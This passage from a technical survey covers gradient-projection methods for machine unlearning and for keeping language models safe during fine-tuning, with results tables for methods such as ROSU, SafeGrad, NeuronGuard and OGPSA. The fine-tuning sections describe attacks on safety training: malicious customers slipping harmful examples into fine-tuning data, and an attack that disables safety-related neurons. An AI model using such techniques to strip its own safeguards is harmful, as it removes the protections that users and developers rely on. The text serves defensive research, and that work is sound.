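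The mask doesn't depend on r, so it can't separate harmful changes from harmless ones. In the example, both entries of f are 1, although only a change to the first parameter affects the retain loss. *GRIN+* (Huang and Wang, 2026) instead divides the size of each parameter's forget gradient by the size of its retain gradient, which would rank the second parameter above the first.

It is also unclear how much the choice of weights matters. In *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026) removed single classes from an image classifier using SalUn's mask, a random mask of the same size, or no mask, with the same loss, learning rate and amount of training. The forgotten class was equally recoverable from the network's internal representations in all three cases. Before any masking, about 92 percent of the squared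 length of f on CIFAR-10 lay in the last layers, so every version changed much the same part of the network. The masks for different classes also overlapped heavily.

Fan and colleagues mostly compared outputs after removing random images, while Habbati and colleagues looked for traces of a whole class inside the network. Fan and colleagues also found that random masks in an image generator produced noisy images and degraded the classes that should have stayed intact. The mask may therefore affect how cleanly a network's outputs change without affecting how much information remains inside it.

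### Steering toward parameters with less conflict

Patel and Qiu's method, LUR, takes a trial step down the retain loss and evaluates the forget loss there. With L_r for the retain loss and L_f for the forget loss, it minimises

L_r(θ) − L_f(θ − αr)

where α is the length of the trial step relative to r. By the first-order rule, this is approximately

L_r(θ) − L_f(θ) + α f·r

The last term penalises a positive f·r. Projection corrects a single step, whereas this penalty pushes the parameters toward regions where forgetting and retention conflict less. Patel and Qiu got the best results with α = 0.01. Larger values made training unstable, and very small ones reduced the method to a plain sum of the two objectives.

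The table compares the average gap of LUR with that of the plain sum. The faces come from photographs of 307 people, and the task is to forget some of these people entirely.

| Data to forget | Plain sum | LUR |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random 10% | 3.15 | 0.89 |
| CIFAR-10, random 50% | 3.51 | 2.62 |
| CIFAR-100, random 10% | 4.28 | 3.96 |
| CIFAR-100, random 50% | 15.64 | 8.07 |
| Faces, 10% of people | 0.17 | 0.10 |
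| Faces, 50% of people | 18.70 | 0.95 |

LUR helped most when the model had to forget half the people. It kept accuracy on the remaining people's training photographs near 100 percent, while the plain sum cut it to 68 percent. In Patel and Qiu's own comparison, however, SalUn did better than LUR at forgetting half the data on CIFAR-10, with a gap of 2.18 against 2.62. The evidence that LUR works by reducing conflict is also limited, because they plotted the cosine for only one convolutional layer.

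### Forgetting at right angles to the retain gradient

ROSU, a method by Cai, Choi and colleagues, builds on Unlearning-Aware Minimization (UAM), which Hoki Kim and colleagues introduced in 2025. UAM shifts the parameters a short distance ρ along f, computes the retain gradient at the shifted point, and uses that gradient to update the original parameters. This prepares the network to perform well on the retain set after it has begun to forget.

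When f and r are positively coupled, the shift raises the retain loss, and the retain step must first undo that increase. ROSU avoids this by removing the component of f along r and rescaling the result to length ρ. In the example, UAM's shift raises the forget loss by 1.41ρ and the retain loss by 0.71ρ, while ROSU's raises the forget loss by ρ and leaves the retain loss unchanged to first order. In general, ROSU's increase in forget loss equals UAM's multiplied by the sine of the angle between f and r, which is 71 percent of UAM's increase here. Plain projection keeps only half because it doesn't restore the step's length.

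Each ROSU update combines a forgetting step along the projected direction with a retain step that uses the gradient at the shifted point. The next table gives the total difference from retraining in forget, retain and test accuracy. Tiny-ImageNet is a set of photographs in 200 classes. The projection baseline uses PCGrad's formula but projects only the forget gradient, and does so whatever the sign of its inner product with the retain gradient.

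| Method | CIFAR-10, one class | CIFAR-10, random 10% | Tiny-ImageNet, one class | Tiny-ImageNet, random 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 24.95 | 100.26 | 16.98 | 219.17 |
| Projection only | 3.70 | 4.08 | 2.52 | 26.57 |
| UAM | 0.83 | 2.43 | 1.27 | 16.35 |
| ROSU | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.01 | 3.74 |

A network that forgets nothing scores about 100 when the data to be forgotten is a class, but only about 5 when it is a random tenth of CIFAR-10, so projection's 4.08 there is barely better than leaving the network unchanged. The totals also omit the membership inference attack, on which ROSU did less well. After random forgetting on CIFAR-10, ROSU was 3.7 points from the retrained network on this measure, slightly further than UAM and a point further than projection.

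Cai, Choi and colleagues also ran each half of the update by itself on CIFAR-10:

| Version | Retain accuracy, one class | Forget accuracy, one class | Retain accuracy, random 10% | Forget accuracy, random 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained network | 99.99% | 0.00% | 99.99% | 95.11% |
| Full ROSU | 99.96% | 0.00% | 99.84% | 95.13% |
| Forgetting step only | 86.96% | 0.00% | 1.41% | 0.32% |
| Retain step only | 100.00% | 99.91% | 99.91% | 99.66% |

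Every forgetting step was at right angles to the measured retain gradient, yet in random forgetting these steps alone destroyed the network, so ROSU's good retention depends heavily on continued training on the retain set. Such a step can still raise the retain loss because of curvature, and because a retain gradient from a small batch is only an estimate. It can also raise the loss on individual retained examples, since the gradient is an average. When Cai, Choi and colleagues protected the gradients of eight sampled examples instead of the average, the total difference for random forgetting on CIFAR-100 fell from 0.67 to 0.18, although protecting two examples worked better than protecting four.

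ROSU's lead was smaller on language models. TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning) tests whether a model can forget facts about some invented authors while remembering facts about the others. Its overall score combines removal of the facts, resistance to membership attacks and general usefulness. ROSU scored 0.58, compared with 0.54 for the next-best method and 0.61 for a model that had never learned the facts. PCGrad scored 0.06 because it removed so much that an attacker could easily tell the model apart from one that had never seen the data.

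WMDP is a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. No retrained model is available for comparison, so the target is the 25 percent accuracy expected from guessing. ROSU lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 63.7 to 28.9 percent on biology and from 44.0 to 24.6 percent on cybersecurity. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 58.1 to 57.0 percent.

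### Using small gradients as a sign of conflict

In *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning*, Bai, Zheng and colleagues (2026) look for conflict between forgetting and retention without computing a separate gradient for each. They add the two objectives, take the gradient of the sum for each weight matrix, and use singular value decomposition to split it into directions ranked by strength. They then drop the weakest 30 percent, reasoning that if both objectives have a substantial gradient along some direction but the sum is small, the two gradients must nearly cancel.

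Dropping small entries from the summed gradient removes conflict only where the two objectives' gradients are about equal in size. To vary the earlier example, let f = (1, 1) and r = (0.9, 0), so the summed gradient is −f + r = (−0.1, −1). Dropping the small first entry removes the conflict. But if r = (0.2, 0), the sum is (−0.8, −1), and the first entry is too large to drop even though it still raises the retain loss. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that measuring the alignment directly might work better, but it would take more computation.

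Adding their filter to SalUn reduced the average gap from 1.21 to 1.10 for unlearning a random tenth of CIFAR-10, from 3.91 to 3.21 for half of it, and from 7.40 to 5.35 for a tenth of Tiny-ImageNet. The first improvement is small compared with the difference between published gaps for SalUn alone in that setting, which Fan and colleagues report as 1.15 and Patel and Qiu as 2.15.

The two larger improvements don't fit the explanation well. Removing conflict should improve retention, but test accuracy fell by about two points in both cases, and the gap shrank mainly because the network forgot more. The results for an image generator fit better, since the filter improved the quality of the remaining classes by about 24 percent on a standard measure. On TOFU, the filter slightly improved five of six average scores and lowered the other.

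### Separation is easiest when the data already differ

Cai, Choi and colleagues found positive coupling in every setting where they measured it. It was low when the forget set was a whole class, which has its own label and some distinctive visual features. It was high for random forgetting, where the forget set is a random tenth of the photographs and resembles the rest, and for TOFU, where the model has to separate facts about one invented author from similar facts about another.

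On CIFAR-10, where a class is a tenth of the data, gradient ascent left retain accuracy at 88 percent after forgetting one class but at an average of 64 percent after forgetting a random tenth. The three random-forgetting runs varied so much that at least one must have collapsed. When coupling is low, projection removes little of the forgetting step, but plain ascent also does less harm. Retention most needs protection when coupling is high, and projection then removes much of the forgetting step. The estimate of r also matters more when coupling is high, and small retain batches did more damage in random forgetting than in class forgetting.

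Different data are not always enough, since the plain sum failed on half the faces. The choice of retain set also matters. The WMDP test used WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, which is much easier to separate from hazardous biology than legitimate research on the same organisms would be. A good MMLU score therefore doesn't rule out damage to closely related knowledge.

### Can the knowledge come back?

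A network may stop giving an answer while still holding the information behind it. After a network had unlearned a CIFAR-10 class, Habbati and colleagues could recover the class from its internal representations about 52 percentage points better than from those of a network retrained without it. When they froze the last layers to force the changes into earlier ones, the network could still forget the class in its outputs, but a linear classifier could identify it from the internal representations. On CIFAR-100, the class was about equally recoverable from the unlearned and retrained networks, probably because features learned from similar classes are enough to recognise a missing one.

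Further training can make such remnants affect a model's behaviour again. Habbati and colleagues cite studies from 2025 and 2026 that found networks retained substantial information about forgotten data despite near-zero accuracy on that data, and a 2024 study in which a few corrective examples reversed apparent forgetting. OpenUnlearning, a 2025 benchmark suite for language models, includes relearning among its stress tests. The TOFU and WMDP scores above describe models immediately after unlearning, so they don't measure whether the forgetting lasts.

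The first-order rule suggests two ways for knowledge to return. If f·r is still positive after unlearning, ordinary training on the retain set also lowers the forget loss, even though the set contains no forgotten examples. With f = (1, 1) and r = (1, 0), a step of −ηr lowers the forget loss by η. Training on the forgotten material can also reverse a projected step. The step (0, 1) left the retain loss unchanged, and so does its reverse, (0, −1), so keeping the retain loss low does not prevent relearning.

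Some methods try to make forgetting last. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025) shift the parameters to imitate a relearning attack and train the model so that the knowledge stays forgotten even after the shift. Habbati and colleagues argue for losses that act directly on internal representations. Gradient routing starts earlier, confining chosen knowledge to a removable part of the network as it is learned.

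## Can gradient projection keep a language model safe during fine-tuning?

Further training can undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests, just as it can bring back unlearned knowledge. This matters most to companies that sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer supplies the data, and a malicious one can slip in harmful examples. The company trains and runs the model, so it may be liable for what the model writes.

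Fine-tuning on harmless data can also make a model less safe. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 3,000 random examples from Dolly, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. Harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set, then succeeded 12.7 percent of the time, up from 2.1 percent before fine-tuning.

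Gradient projection treats safe behaviour like an old task in continual learning and protects it with the same one-sided formula. Developers can instead use it to protect a model's abilities while they train it to be safer.

### Projecting the customer's gradient

SafeGrad, the method of Yi and colleagues, does the following at each step:

1. Compute the user gradient on a batch of the customer's data.
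2. Compute the safety gradient on a batch drawn from 100 trusted examples, which pair harmful requests with safe responses.
3. If the two conflict, project the user gradient off the safety gradient.
4. Add the safety gradient, multiplied by a weight ρ (1 by default), and update the model.

On the safety examples, SafeGrad trains the model to match the original model's whole distribution of next-word predictions. Its loss there is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from the other. An ordinary training loss would reward only the exact words of the safe response.

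Yi and colleagues first measured the cosine between the user and safety gradients. It was 0.02 when the customer's data were entirely harmless, −0.05 when a quarter of the examples were harmful, and −0.16 when all of them were.

The main test used Gemma-3-4B, fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, mostly film-review sentences labelled as positive or negative, plus some harmful requests and answers. The harmful score is the percentage of responses to 1,000 harmful test prompts that Llama Guard, a safety classifier, flagged as unsafe. The averages cover five datasets with 5 to 25 percent harmful examples.

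| Method | Harmful score, 5% harmful data | Harmful score, 25% harmful data | Average harmful score | Average task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 34.9 | 53.8 | 49.36 | 94.29% |
| Mixing in the safety examples | 3.1 | 37.5 | 22.84 | 94.22% |
| Safety prompt restored after training | 3.7 | 19.7 | 11.70 | 93.39% |
| SafeGrad | 3.3 | 4.2 | 4.02 | 93.71% |

Mixing in safety examples works about as well as SafeGrad when little of the data is harmful, but it fails as the harmful share grows. SafeGrad's score hardly changes, and it lowers task accuracy by about half a point. The third method leaves out the safety system prompt during fine-tuning and restores it at deployment. This alone did better than mixing in safety examples, without using safety gradients.

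SafeGrad also kept average harmful scores low on Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, at 2.92 and 5.78. On school mathematics problems it reached 66.2 percent accuracy, compared with 60.0 percent for plain fine-tuning, so protecting safety doesn't always reduce task performance.

### How much of the protection comes from projection?

The paper's measurements with 20 percent harmful data give a partial answer. Here the refusal loss is the ordinary training loss on the safe responses.

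| Method | Harmful score | Task accuracy | GPU memory × time (GB-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 54.1 | 94.38% | 7.3 |
| Mixing in the safety examples | 32.7 | 93.81% | – |
| Projection with the refusal loss | 11.7 | 93.69% | 14.4 |
| Projection with the KL loss | 4.4 | 93.46% | 27.7 |

Switching from mixing to projection cuts the harmful score by 21 points, and changing the loss cuts it by another 7. But the first change also gives the safety data more weight. When 100 safety examples are mixed into 1,000 others, they make up about a tenth of the training data, whereas SafeGrad draws a separate safety batch at every step and gives its gradient a full weight of 1. Some of the 21 points may come from that extra weight. There is no run with the same separate batches and weight but no projection, and none with the KL loss but no projection.

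The small cosines are another reason for caution. At −0.05, projection removes only 0.25 percent of the progress that the user gradient makes on its own loss. Even at −0.16, about 97 percent survives. So projection hardly slows the learning of the customer's data, including the harmful part. What it changes is the weight on safety. The final step is

g_user + (ρ + k) g_safe, where k = |cos| × ‖g_user‖ / ‖g_safe‖

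If the gradients are equally long and their cosine is −0.05, k is 0.05 and projection makes almost no difference. If the cosine is the same but the user gradient is 20 times as long as the safety gradient, k is 1, which doubles the weight on safety. Projection therefore matters most when the safety gradient is short relative to the user gradient, as it probably is in a model that already refuses reliably.

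The choice of loss matters more when safety examples are scarce. With ten safety examples and 10% of the fine-tuning data harmful, projection gave a harmful score of 31.5 with the refusal loss and 4.6 with the KL loss. The model probably memorises the ten refusals quickly, so their loss gradient nearly vanishes, as A-GEM's reference gradient does on an easy task, and projecting off it protects very little.

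The KL loss behaves differently. Before training starts, the model is identical to the original, so the divergence is zero and so is its gradient. Nearby, the loss is approximately ½ΔᵀFΔ, where Δ is the change in the parameters so far and F is the Fisher information matrix for the safety prompts. Its gradient is FΔ. After one plain step on the user's data, Δ = −ηg_user, so the inner product of the user and safety gradients is

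−η g_userᵀ F g_user

as long as the user gradient stays the same. This is never positive, and it is negative whenever the step has changed the predictions on the safety prompts. With this loss, conflict mostly means that the next step would take the model further in a direction in which it has already drifted.

SafeGrad resembles Elastic Weight Consolidation, which also uses Fisher information to keep a model near its old parameters. This constraint could explain some of SafeGrad's success, even without projection.

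### Correcting either gradient at random

NeuronGuard defends against a different threat, attacks on a model that has already been fine-tuned on clean data. Every 200 steps, it identifies the 5 percent of neurons in each layer that best predict whether a prompt is harmful. It then trains the model to refuse harmful requests even when those neurons are switched off, so that refusal depends on more of the network.

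NeuronGuard chooses at random which of two conflicting gradients to project, so the safety objective loses the guarantee it has under one-sided projection. In the worked example, the task gradient is (4, 0) and the safety gradient is (−1, 1).

| Gradient corrected | Total step | Change in task loss | Change in safety loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (3, 1) | −12η | +2η |
| Task | (1, 3) | −4η | −2η |
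| Safety | (4, 1) | −16η | +3η |

Correcting the safety gradient raises the safety loss more than simply adding the two gradients would, because the correction removes the part of the safety gradient that conflicts with the task gradient but leaves the task gradient unchanged. Averaged over the two choices of which gradient to correct, the safety loss rises by 0.5η. *NeuronGuard* describes the corrected update as moving in "mutually non-opposing directions". That is true of the two vectors it adds, but their sum can still raise the original safety loss.

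NeuronGuard cut the success rate of NeuroStrike, an attack that disables safety-related neurons, from 89 to 4 percent on a Llama model. With the defense, accuracy on film reviews fell only from 93 to 92 percent, but Qwen's accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 65 to 58 percent.

Most of the protection against NeuroStrike probably comes from training with neurons switched off. When the researchers used another method to choose a fixed set of neurons, the attack succeeded 29 percent of the time. They also tried leaving out the projection and projecting both gradients at once, and report that each change led to either more successful attacks or lower accuracy.

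### Protecting several directions

SafeGrad protects one direction at a time, the average gradient of the current safety batch. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, argue that the gradients of different safety examples lie mostly in a low-rank subspace, meaning a few directions account for most of them. Gradients for ordinary tasks spread over many more directions. Zhang and colleagues find that the two subspaces are often negatively correlated, which causes conflict during fine-tuning.

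Safety-preserving fine-tuning (SPF) removes the parts of the user gradient that conflict with the safety subspace. Its developers report that it recovers nearly all of the original model's safety while maintaining task performance, even when the user's data are adversarial or fine-tuning is extensive. They also prove that training still converges on the user's task and that the drift in safety stays bounded.

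The most surprising claim is that a single example is enough to estimate the main safety direction. One example usually gives a poor estimate of a gradient, so if the claim is true, measuring conflict accurately would take much less work. It requires safety examples to have very similar gradients. Even if they do, the direction they share might not be specific to safety, and *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) disputes that it is.

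A related approach chooses which parts of the weights to protect before fine-tuning begins. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) runs harmful prompts through the model and uses the responses to split each weight matrix into components ranked by their importance for safety. It freezes the most important components and builds the trainable LoRA matrices from the least important. The method doesn't need to test for gradient conflict, but its ranking could become outdated as the rest of the model changes.

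### Adding safety without losing ability

Safety training has its own side effects. A model that learns to refuse more may also become worse at following instructions or answering factual questions, a loss that researchers call the alignment tax. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, treat general ability as the old task and safety as the new one. Their method, Orthogonal Gradient Projection for Safety Alignment (OGPSA), works as follows:

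1. Every K steps, compute one gradient on examples of helpful answers and another on examples of truthful answers, drawn from sets of 200 each.
2. Turn these into two directions of length 1 at right angles to each other, u₁ and u₂.
3. At every step, compute the safety gradient g and replace it with g − (g·u₁)u₁ − (g·u₂)u₂.
4. Update the model with the result.

Step 3 does not test for conflict. Suppose the safety gradient is (4, 0) and the only protected gradient is (1, 1). These gradients do not conflict, and an ordinary step lowers the safety loss by 16η and the ability loss by 4η. OGPSA still projects, replacing the safety gradient with (2, −2), which lowers the safety loss by only 8η and leaves the ability loss unchanged. A one-sided rule, which projects only when gradients conflict, would have kept the ordinary step.

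Sun and colleagues trained two models on 10,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. They first used supervised fine-tuning and then direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives some of their ten scores; higher is better.

| Test | Llama, original | Llama, standard | Llama, OGPSA | Qwen, original | Qwen, standard | Qwen, OGPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
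| Refusing toxic requests (WildChat) | 15.8 | 59.4 | 45.8 | 16.0 | 65.8 | 63.6 |
| Resisting jailbreaks (StrongReject) | 56.6 | 99.9 | 94.5 | 44.8 | 95.5 | 97.1 |
| Refusing stereotype questions | 89.9 | 72.6 | 88.1 | 96.7 | 99.6 | 100.0 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 67.3 | 43.3 | 57.7 | 64.3 | 51.9 | 64.0 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 1.9 | 0.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 71.1 | 69.0 | 70.0 | 73.5 | 72.1 | 70.6 |

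On Qwen, OGPSA restored almost all of the lost instruction-following ability with little loss of safety. On Llama, it restored somewhat more than half, but the model refused noticeably fewer toxic requests.

OGPSA raised the headline measure, the "average gain" over the original model, from 33.98 to 42.74 percent on Qwen and from 19.74 to 32.98 percent on Llama. These figures match the average of the percentage changes in the ten scores, which gives heavy weight to tests with low starting scores. SimpleQA alone contributes 7.5 of the 8.8 points of improvement on Qwen. Without it, the average gain rises only from 47.1 to 48.5 percent on Qwen and falls from 31.4 to 28.6 percent on Llama. Sun and colleagues advise against drawing conclusions from the aggregate alone, and the individual scores are better evidence.

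With DPO on Qwen, projection improved SimpleQA accuracy only when the protected directions were kept up to date. Accuracy was 1.57 percent without projection, 3.35 percent when the directions were refreshed every five steps, and 1.50 percent when they stayed fixed. With 10,000 pairs in batches of 128, the whole DPO stage lasts only about 78 steps, so directions measured at the start quickly stopped helping on this test.

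The choice of reference data has less predictable effects. In supervised fine-tuning, protecting only the helpfulness gradient raised SimpleQA accuracy from 0.79 to 1.16 percent, while protecting only the truthfulness gradient raised it to 3.70 percent. Using 200 school mathematics problems as the reference data raised it almost as much, to 3.44 percent, even though they contain none of the relevant facts. The protected direction may represent something broader than the ability that the reference data tests, such as a tendency to attempt an answer instead of refusing.

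Supervised fine-tuning with OGPSA took 2 hours 56 minutes, compared with 1 hour 49 minutes for standard training and 4 hours 5 minutes for mixing in 10,000 general examples. Mixing also weakened safety considerably, but Sun and colleagues tried only one mixture. A fair comparison would tune the mixture's proportions first, as in multi-task learning.

### Selecting examples by gradient size

Bach and colleagues need neither safety examples nor a second gradient. They compute the length of each training example's gradient and avoid the examples with the longest ones. To test the idea, they fine-tuned two models on different fifths of Dolly and measured the success rate of harmful requests:

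| Training examples | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Gradients closest to the median length | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| Random | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Longest gradients | 18.4% | 15.1% |

The method first drops examples whose loss is more than one standard deviation from the batch average. It then keeps the examples whose gradient lengths are closest to the median, usually a fifth of the batch. After Qwen3-4B was trained on four tasks in a row, harmful requests succeeded 6.0 percent of the time, compared with 11.8 percent for random selection and 16.6 percent for standard training. Choosing the shortest gradients instead lowered this to 3.0 percent but reduced task performance by 1.8 points.

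Gradient length could matter because, if all the examples conflict slightly with safety, those with longer gradients do more harm at the same cosine. However, Bach and colleagues found that gradient clipping, which caps this length, was not enough, and they conclude that the kind of example also matters. The longest gradients tended to come from tasks with very short answers, such as classification, where the original model would have written something longer.

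They also looked for a directional effect by comparing example gradients with the direction from the safety-trained weights back to the pretrained ones. Cosine similarities over the whole model were close to zero, so they used only the 1,000 parameters that safety training had changed most in each part of the network. In one part of Qwen's last layer, the average cosine was 0.119 for examples with long gradients and 0.104 for those with moderate ones. The middle layers showed no difference. Direction may therefore play some part, but the selection method works without using it.

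Filtering is limited when the customer's whole task is of the risky kind. If every example asks for a one-word label, as in SafeGrad's film-review test, even an example with a median gradient may harm safety. Filtering also discards most of the data, which may leave a customer with a small dataset too little to train on.

### How far the tests reach

The models in the SafeGrad, NeuronGuard, OGPSA and sample-selection experiments all had 8 billion parameters or fewer, far fewer than today's leading models. Training was also short. SafeGrad's runs took about 1,000 steps and changed only small LoRA matrices, so they don't show how well the method would protect a model through long or repeated fine-tuning of all its weights.

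The safety scores mostly reward refusal. Sun and colleagues used only the harmful requests in XSTest, a test that also includes harmless requests that sound dangerous. A model that refused everything would score very well on their four safety tests, though its ability scores would fall sharply. SafeGrad's accuracy on film reviews also doesn't show whether the model has started refusing reasonable questions about medicine or security.

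The safety examples in the SafeGrad tests were unusually well matched to the threat. The harmful training examples, the safety examples and the test prompts all came from versions of one dataset, BeaverTails. A real attacker might choose a kind of harm that the company's 100 safety examples don't cover. NeuronGuard's test was somewhat harder, because its safety examples came from BeaverTails and its test prompts from StrongReject.

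It is also unclear whether the weights moved in the intended directions. Yi and colleagues show that the cosine is exactly zero after projection, but they trained with AdamW, which can reintroduce the conflict. Measuring the conflict between the safety gradient and the final change in the weights would answer this question.

### The puzzle of harmless data

There is little reason for SafeGrad to project when the customer's data are harmless, because at a cosine of 0.02 between the user and safety gradients, an update along the user gradient would on average lower the safety loss slightly. But Bach and colleagues saw refusals weaken after harmless fine-tuning, and Zhang and colleagues describe the same problem. Yi and colleagues don't report a harmful score for entirely harmless data, so it isn't clear whether their harmless dataset damaged safety or whether SafeGrad would have prevented it.

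Part of the answer may be that the average hid the conflict. If the true cosine is near zero, noise alone makes about half of the measured values negative. The frequent conflicts *NeuronGuard* reports arose on clean film-review data, the same task Yi and colleagues used. NeuronGuard's safety loss is also more demanding, since it requires the model to refuse with important neurons switched off. A loss that the model hasn't yet learned to satisfy leaves more room for conflict.

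The KL loss might also detect damage that a refusal loss misses, since it responds to any drift in the model's predictions on the safety prompts. But it can detect drift only after it begins, and only on those prompts. If harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals through curvature, even a perfectly measured gradient could show no conflict before the damage occurs.

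## Can conflict show which parameters to update and which to freeze?

A cosine near zero between a user gradient and a safety gradient can mean that the two are largely unrelated. It can also mean that they agree strongly in some parts of the network and conflict strongly in others. In the second case, a trainer could update the parts that agree and freeze the rest. Projection, by contrast, keeps every parameter trainable and changes only the direction of the step.

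### How conflicts cancel

Take two objectives, L₁ and L₂, with gradients g₁ = (2, 1) and g₂ = (1, −2). The first parameter contributes 2 to their inner product and the second contributes −2, so the cosine is zero. To first order, a full gradient step on L₁ with learning rate η lowers L₁ by 5η and leaves L₂ unchanged. Moving only the first parameter lowers L₁ by 4η and L₂ by 2η. One-sided projection would not produce this step, because it acts only when the total inner product is negative.

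The attention-head measurements in *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* show the same kind of cancellation. For each head in Llama-3.1-8B, Cai and colleagues compared the safety gradient with a gradient from general-knowledge questions. Their averages imply a cosine of about −0.26 in the quarter of heads with the most conflict and 0.34 in the quarter with the least. The average over all heads was close to zero. Some of this spread may be noise, since cosines are noisier for small blocks of parameters than for the whole model.

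A single cosine for a layer can also hide differences between tokens. In *Beyond Layers*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied Show-o, a 1.3-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images and generates images token by token. A layer's gradient is a sum with one term per token, so they could measure conflict separately for different groups of image tokens. The cosine between the generation and understanding gradients averaged −0.18 for the first quarter of the tokens, which fix the layout, and −0.02 for the last quarter, which fill in texture.

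They then projected the generation gradient only in the 6 stretches, out of 16, with the most conflict. The model's score on an image-understanding test rose from 1,339 to 1,418, compared with 1,397 when the two tasks had separate trainable weights in some layers. Projecting at random positions gave 1,364, about a third of the gain. On a second model, the gain was smaller, and projecting at random positions produced 60 percent of it. Freezing weights can't target the high-conflict positions, because the same weights process every position.

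Conflict can also be local but weak. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026) found conflict concentrated in certain modules during reinforcement learning on several domains, but the cosines between gradients were so small that the paper treats the map of conflict across modules "only as a hint".

### Masks compared with projection

A mask is a list of parameters to freeze. In the original worked example, where g₁ = (4, 0) and g₂ = (−1, 1), freezing the first parameter stops progress on L₁, while projection still lowers L₁ by 8η. Unlike a mask, projection can offset the harm that moving the first parameter does to L₂ by also moving the second, which has no first-order effect on L₁.

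Masking conflicting parameters is a special case of projection. A method can project separately within each block of parameters, such as a layer or module. If every block contains just one parameter, removing the conflicting component removes the whole gradient entry, as a mask would. Splitting blocks into smaller ones never leaves more first-order progress on the corrected objective, because a benefit in one block can no longer offset harm in another.

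Masks do have practical advantages. The trainer can choose one before training and then needs no reference gradient at each step. Adam can't move a frozen weight. If the two gradients have the same sign on every unfrozen parameter, Adam's rescaling can't create a conflict, although momentum still can.

With many tasks, this sign rule leaves very few parameters to train. Hattler and colleagues point out that if signs were random, the share of parameters on which a step agreed with all m tasks would shrink in proportion to 2⁻ᵐ. For ten tasks, that is about one parameter in a thousand. Scaling up the remaining entries to preserve the step's overall size would then make training unstable. They therefore compare the step with one combined direction instead of with each task separately.

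### Recon: separate copies of the conflicting layers

Shi, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *Recon* that methods such as PCGrad barely reduce how often gradients conflict. They trained a network to recognise a digit and an item of clothing in the same image. Compared with ordinary joint training, PCGrad reduced the number of gradient cosines below −0.01 by 4 percent and MGDA by 8 percent, while CAGrad made no difference. These methods aim to correct each step rather than prevent later conflicts, so the result doesn't mean that they failed.

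Recon changes the network instead:

1. Train the shared network for a while, computing the cosine between each pair of task gradients separately for every layer.
2. Count how often each layer's cosines fall below a threshold, such as −0.1.
3. Give each task its own copy of the layers with the highest counts.
4. Train the modified network from scratch.

For the digits and clothing, Recon split 25 layers containing 1.4 percent of the shared parameters. Conflicts below −0.01 fell by at least 67 percent, but part of that drop is automatic because the worst layers are no longer shared, so accuracy is better evidence. With PCGrad, accuracy on the harder task rose from 88.7 to 89.8 percent, while splitting 25 random layers gave between 65.6 and 87.4 percent in three runs. However, the much simpler method of splitting a run of layers at one end of the network reached 89.5 percent.

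The selected layers hardly depended on the tasks. In one architecture, Recon chose the same 25 layers for the digits and clothing as for CelebA's 40 questions about faces. In another, 38 of 40 layers matched between street scenes and indoor scenes. Shi and colleagues find this convenient because one search can serve several datasets. It also suggests that the score partly reflects the layers themselves. The 25 layers averaged less than 0.06 percent of the shared parameters each. Cosines in such small layers vary more by chance, so they would cross a fixed threshold more often even if the tasks were unrelated.

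Separate copies of parameters work when each output belongs to a known task. Requests to a chat model don't come labeled as harmful or harmless, so the same weights that generate the response must also classify the request.

### CAST: training the heads with the least conflict

Conflict-Aware Sparse Tuning (CAST), the head-selection method of Cai and colleagues, keeps one copy of the model. Its conflict score for each head h comes from 500 harmful requests and 500 questions from MMLU, the general-knowledge test:

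O(h) = (1 − cos(g_safe, g_util)) / 2

Here g_safe is the head's gradient for refusing the requests, and g_util is its gradient for answering the questions. The score is 0 if the gradients point in the same direction, 0.5 if they are orthogonal, and 1 if they point in opposite directions.

CAST also switches off each head in turn, then ranks the heads by how much this changes MMLU accuracy and, separately, by how much it changes the refusal rate. With both ranks scaled from 0 to 1, the sensitivity and the final score are

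S(h) = exp(R_gen − R_safe)

C(h) = O(h) × S(h)

Suppose two heads both have a cosine of −0.2, so O is 0.6. If the first ranks 0.9 for general ability and 0.2 for safety, its final score is 1.21. If the second has those two ranks swapped, its score is 0.30. With this formula, S can range from 0.37 to 2.7, but the reported averages fit a range of 1 to 2.7, so the experiments may have rescaled the difference in ranks before taking the exponential.

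Cai and colleagues sorted the heads into four equal groups by C and trained each group separately, with the other heads frozen. They trained on 10,000 requests, half harmful and half harmless, and used LoRA to update only the query matrices. In the table, general ability is the average accuracy on two knowledge tests and two mathematics tests. Safety is the percentage of harmful prompts that the model resisted, averaged over three test sets.

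| Heads trained | Llama, general | Llama, safety | Qwen, general | Qwen, safety | Mistral, general | Mistral, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 66.10 | 67.22 | 76.89 | 57.33 | 35.47 | 50.11 |
| All | 36.78 | 90.61 | 49.91 | 88.67 | 26.07 | 73.03 |
| Random quarter | 57.81 | 94.43 | 70.47 | 78.56 | 30.86 | 66.07 |
| Highest-conflict quarter | 56.02 | 91.79 | 54.83 | 77.32 | 19.27 | 70.22 |
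| Lowest-conflict quarter | 61.34 | 92.62 | 73.29 | 81.50 | 32.54 | 65.14 |

Training the lowest-conflict heads preserved more general ability than training random or highest-conflict heads on all three models. But most of the improvement over full training came from training fewer heads. On Llama, the lowest-conflict quarter beat full training by 25 points and a random quarter beat it by 21. The random quarter was also the safest.

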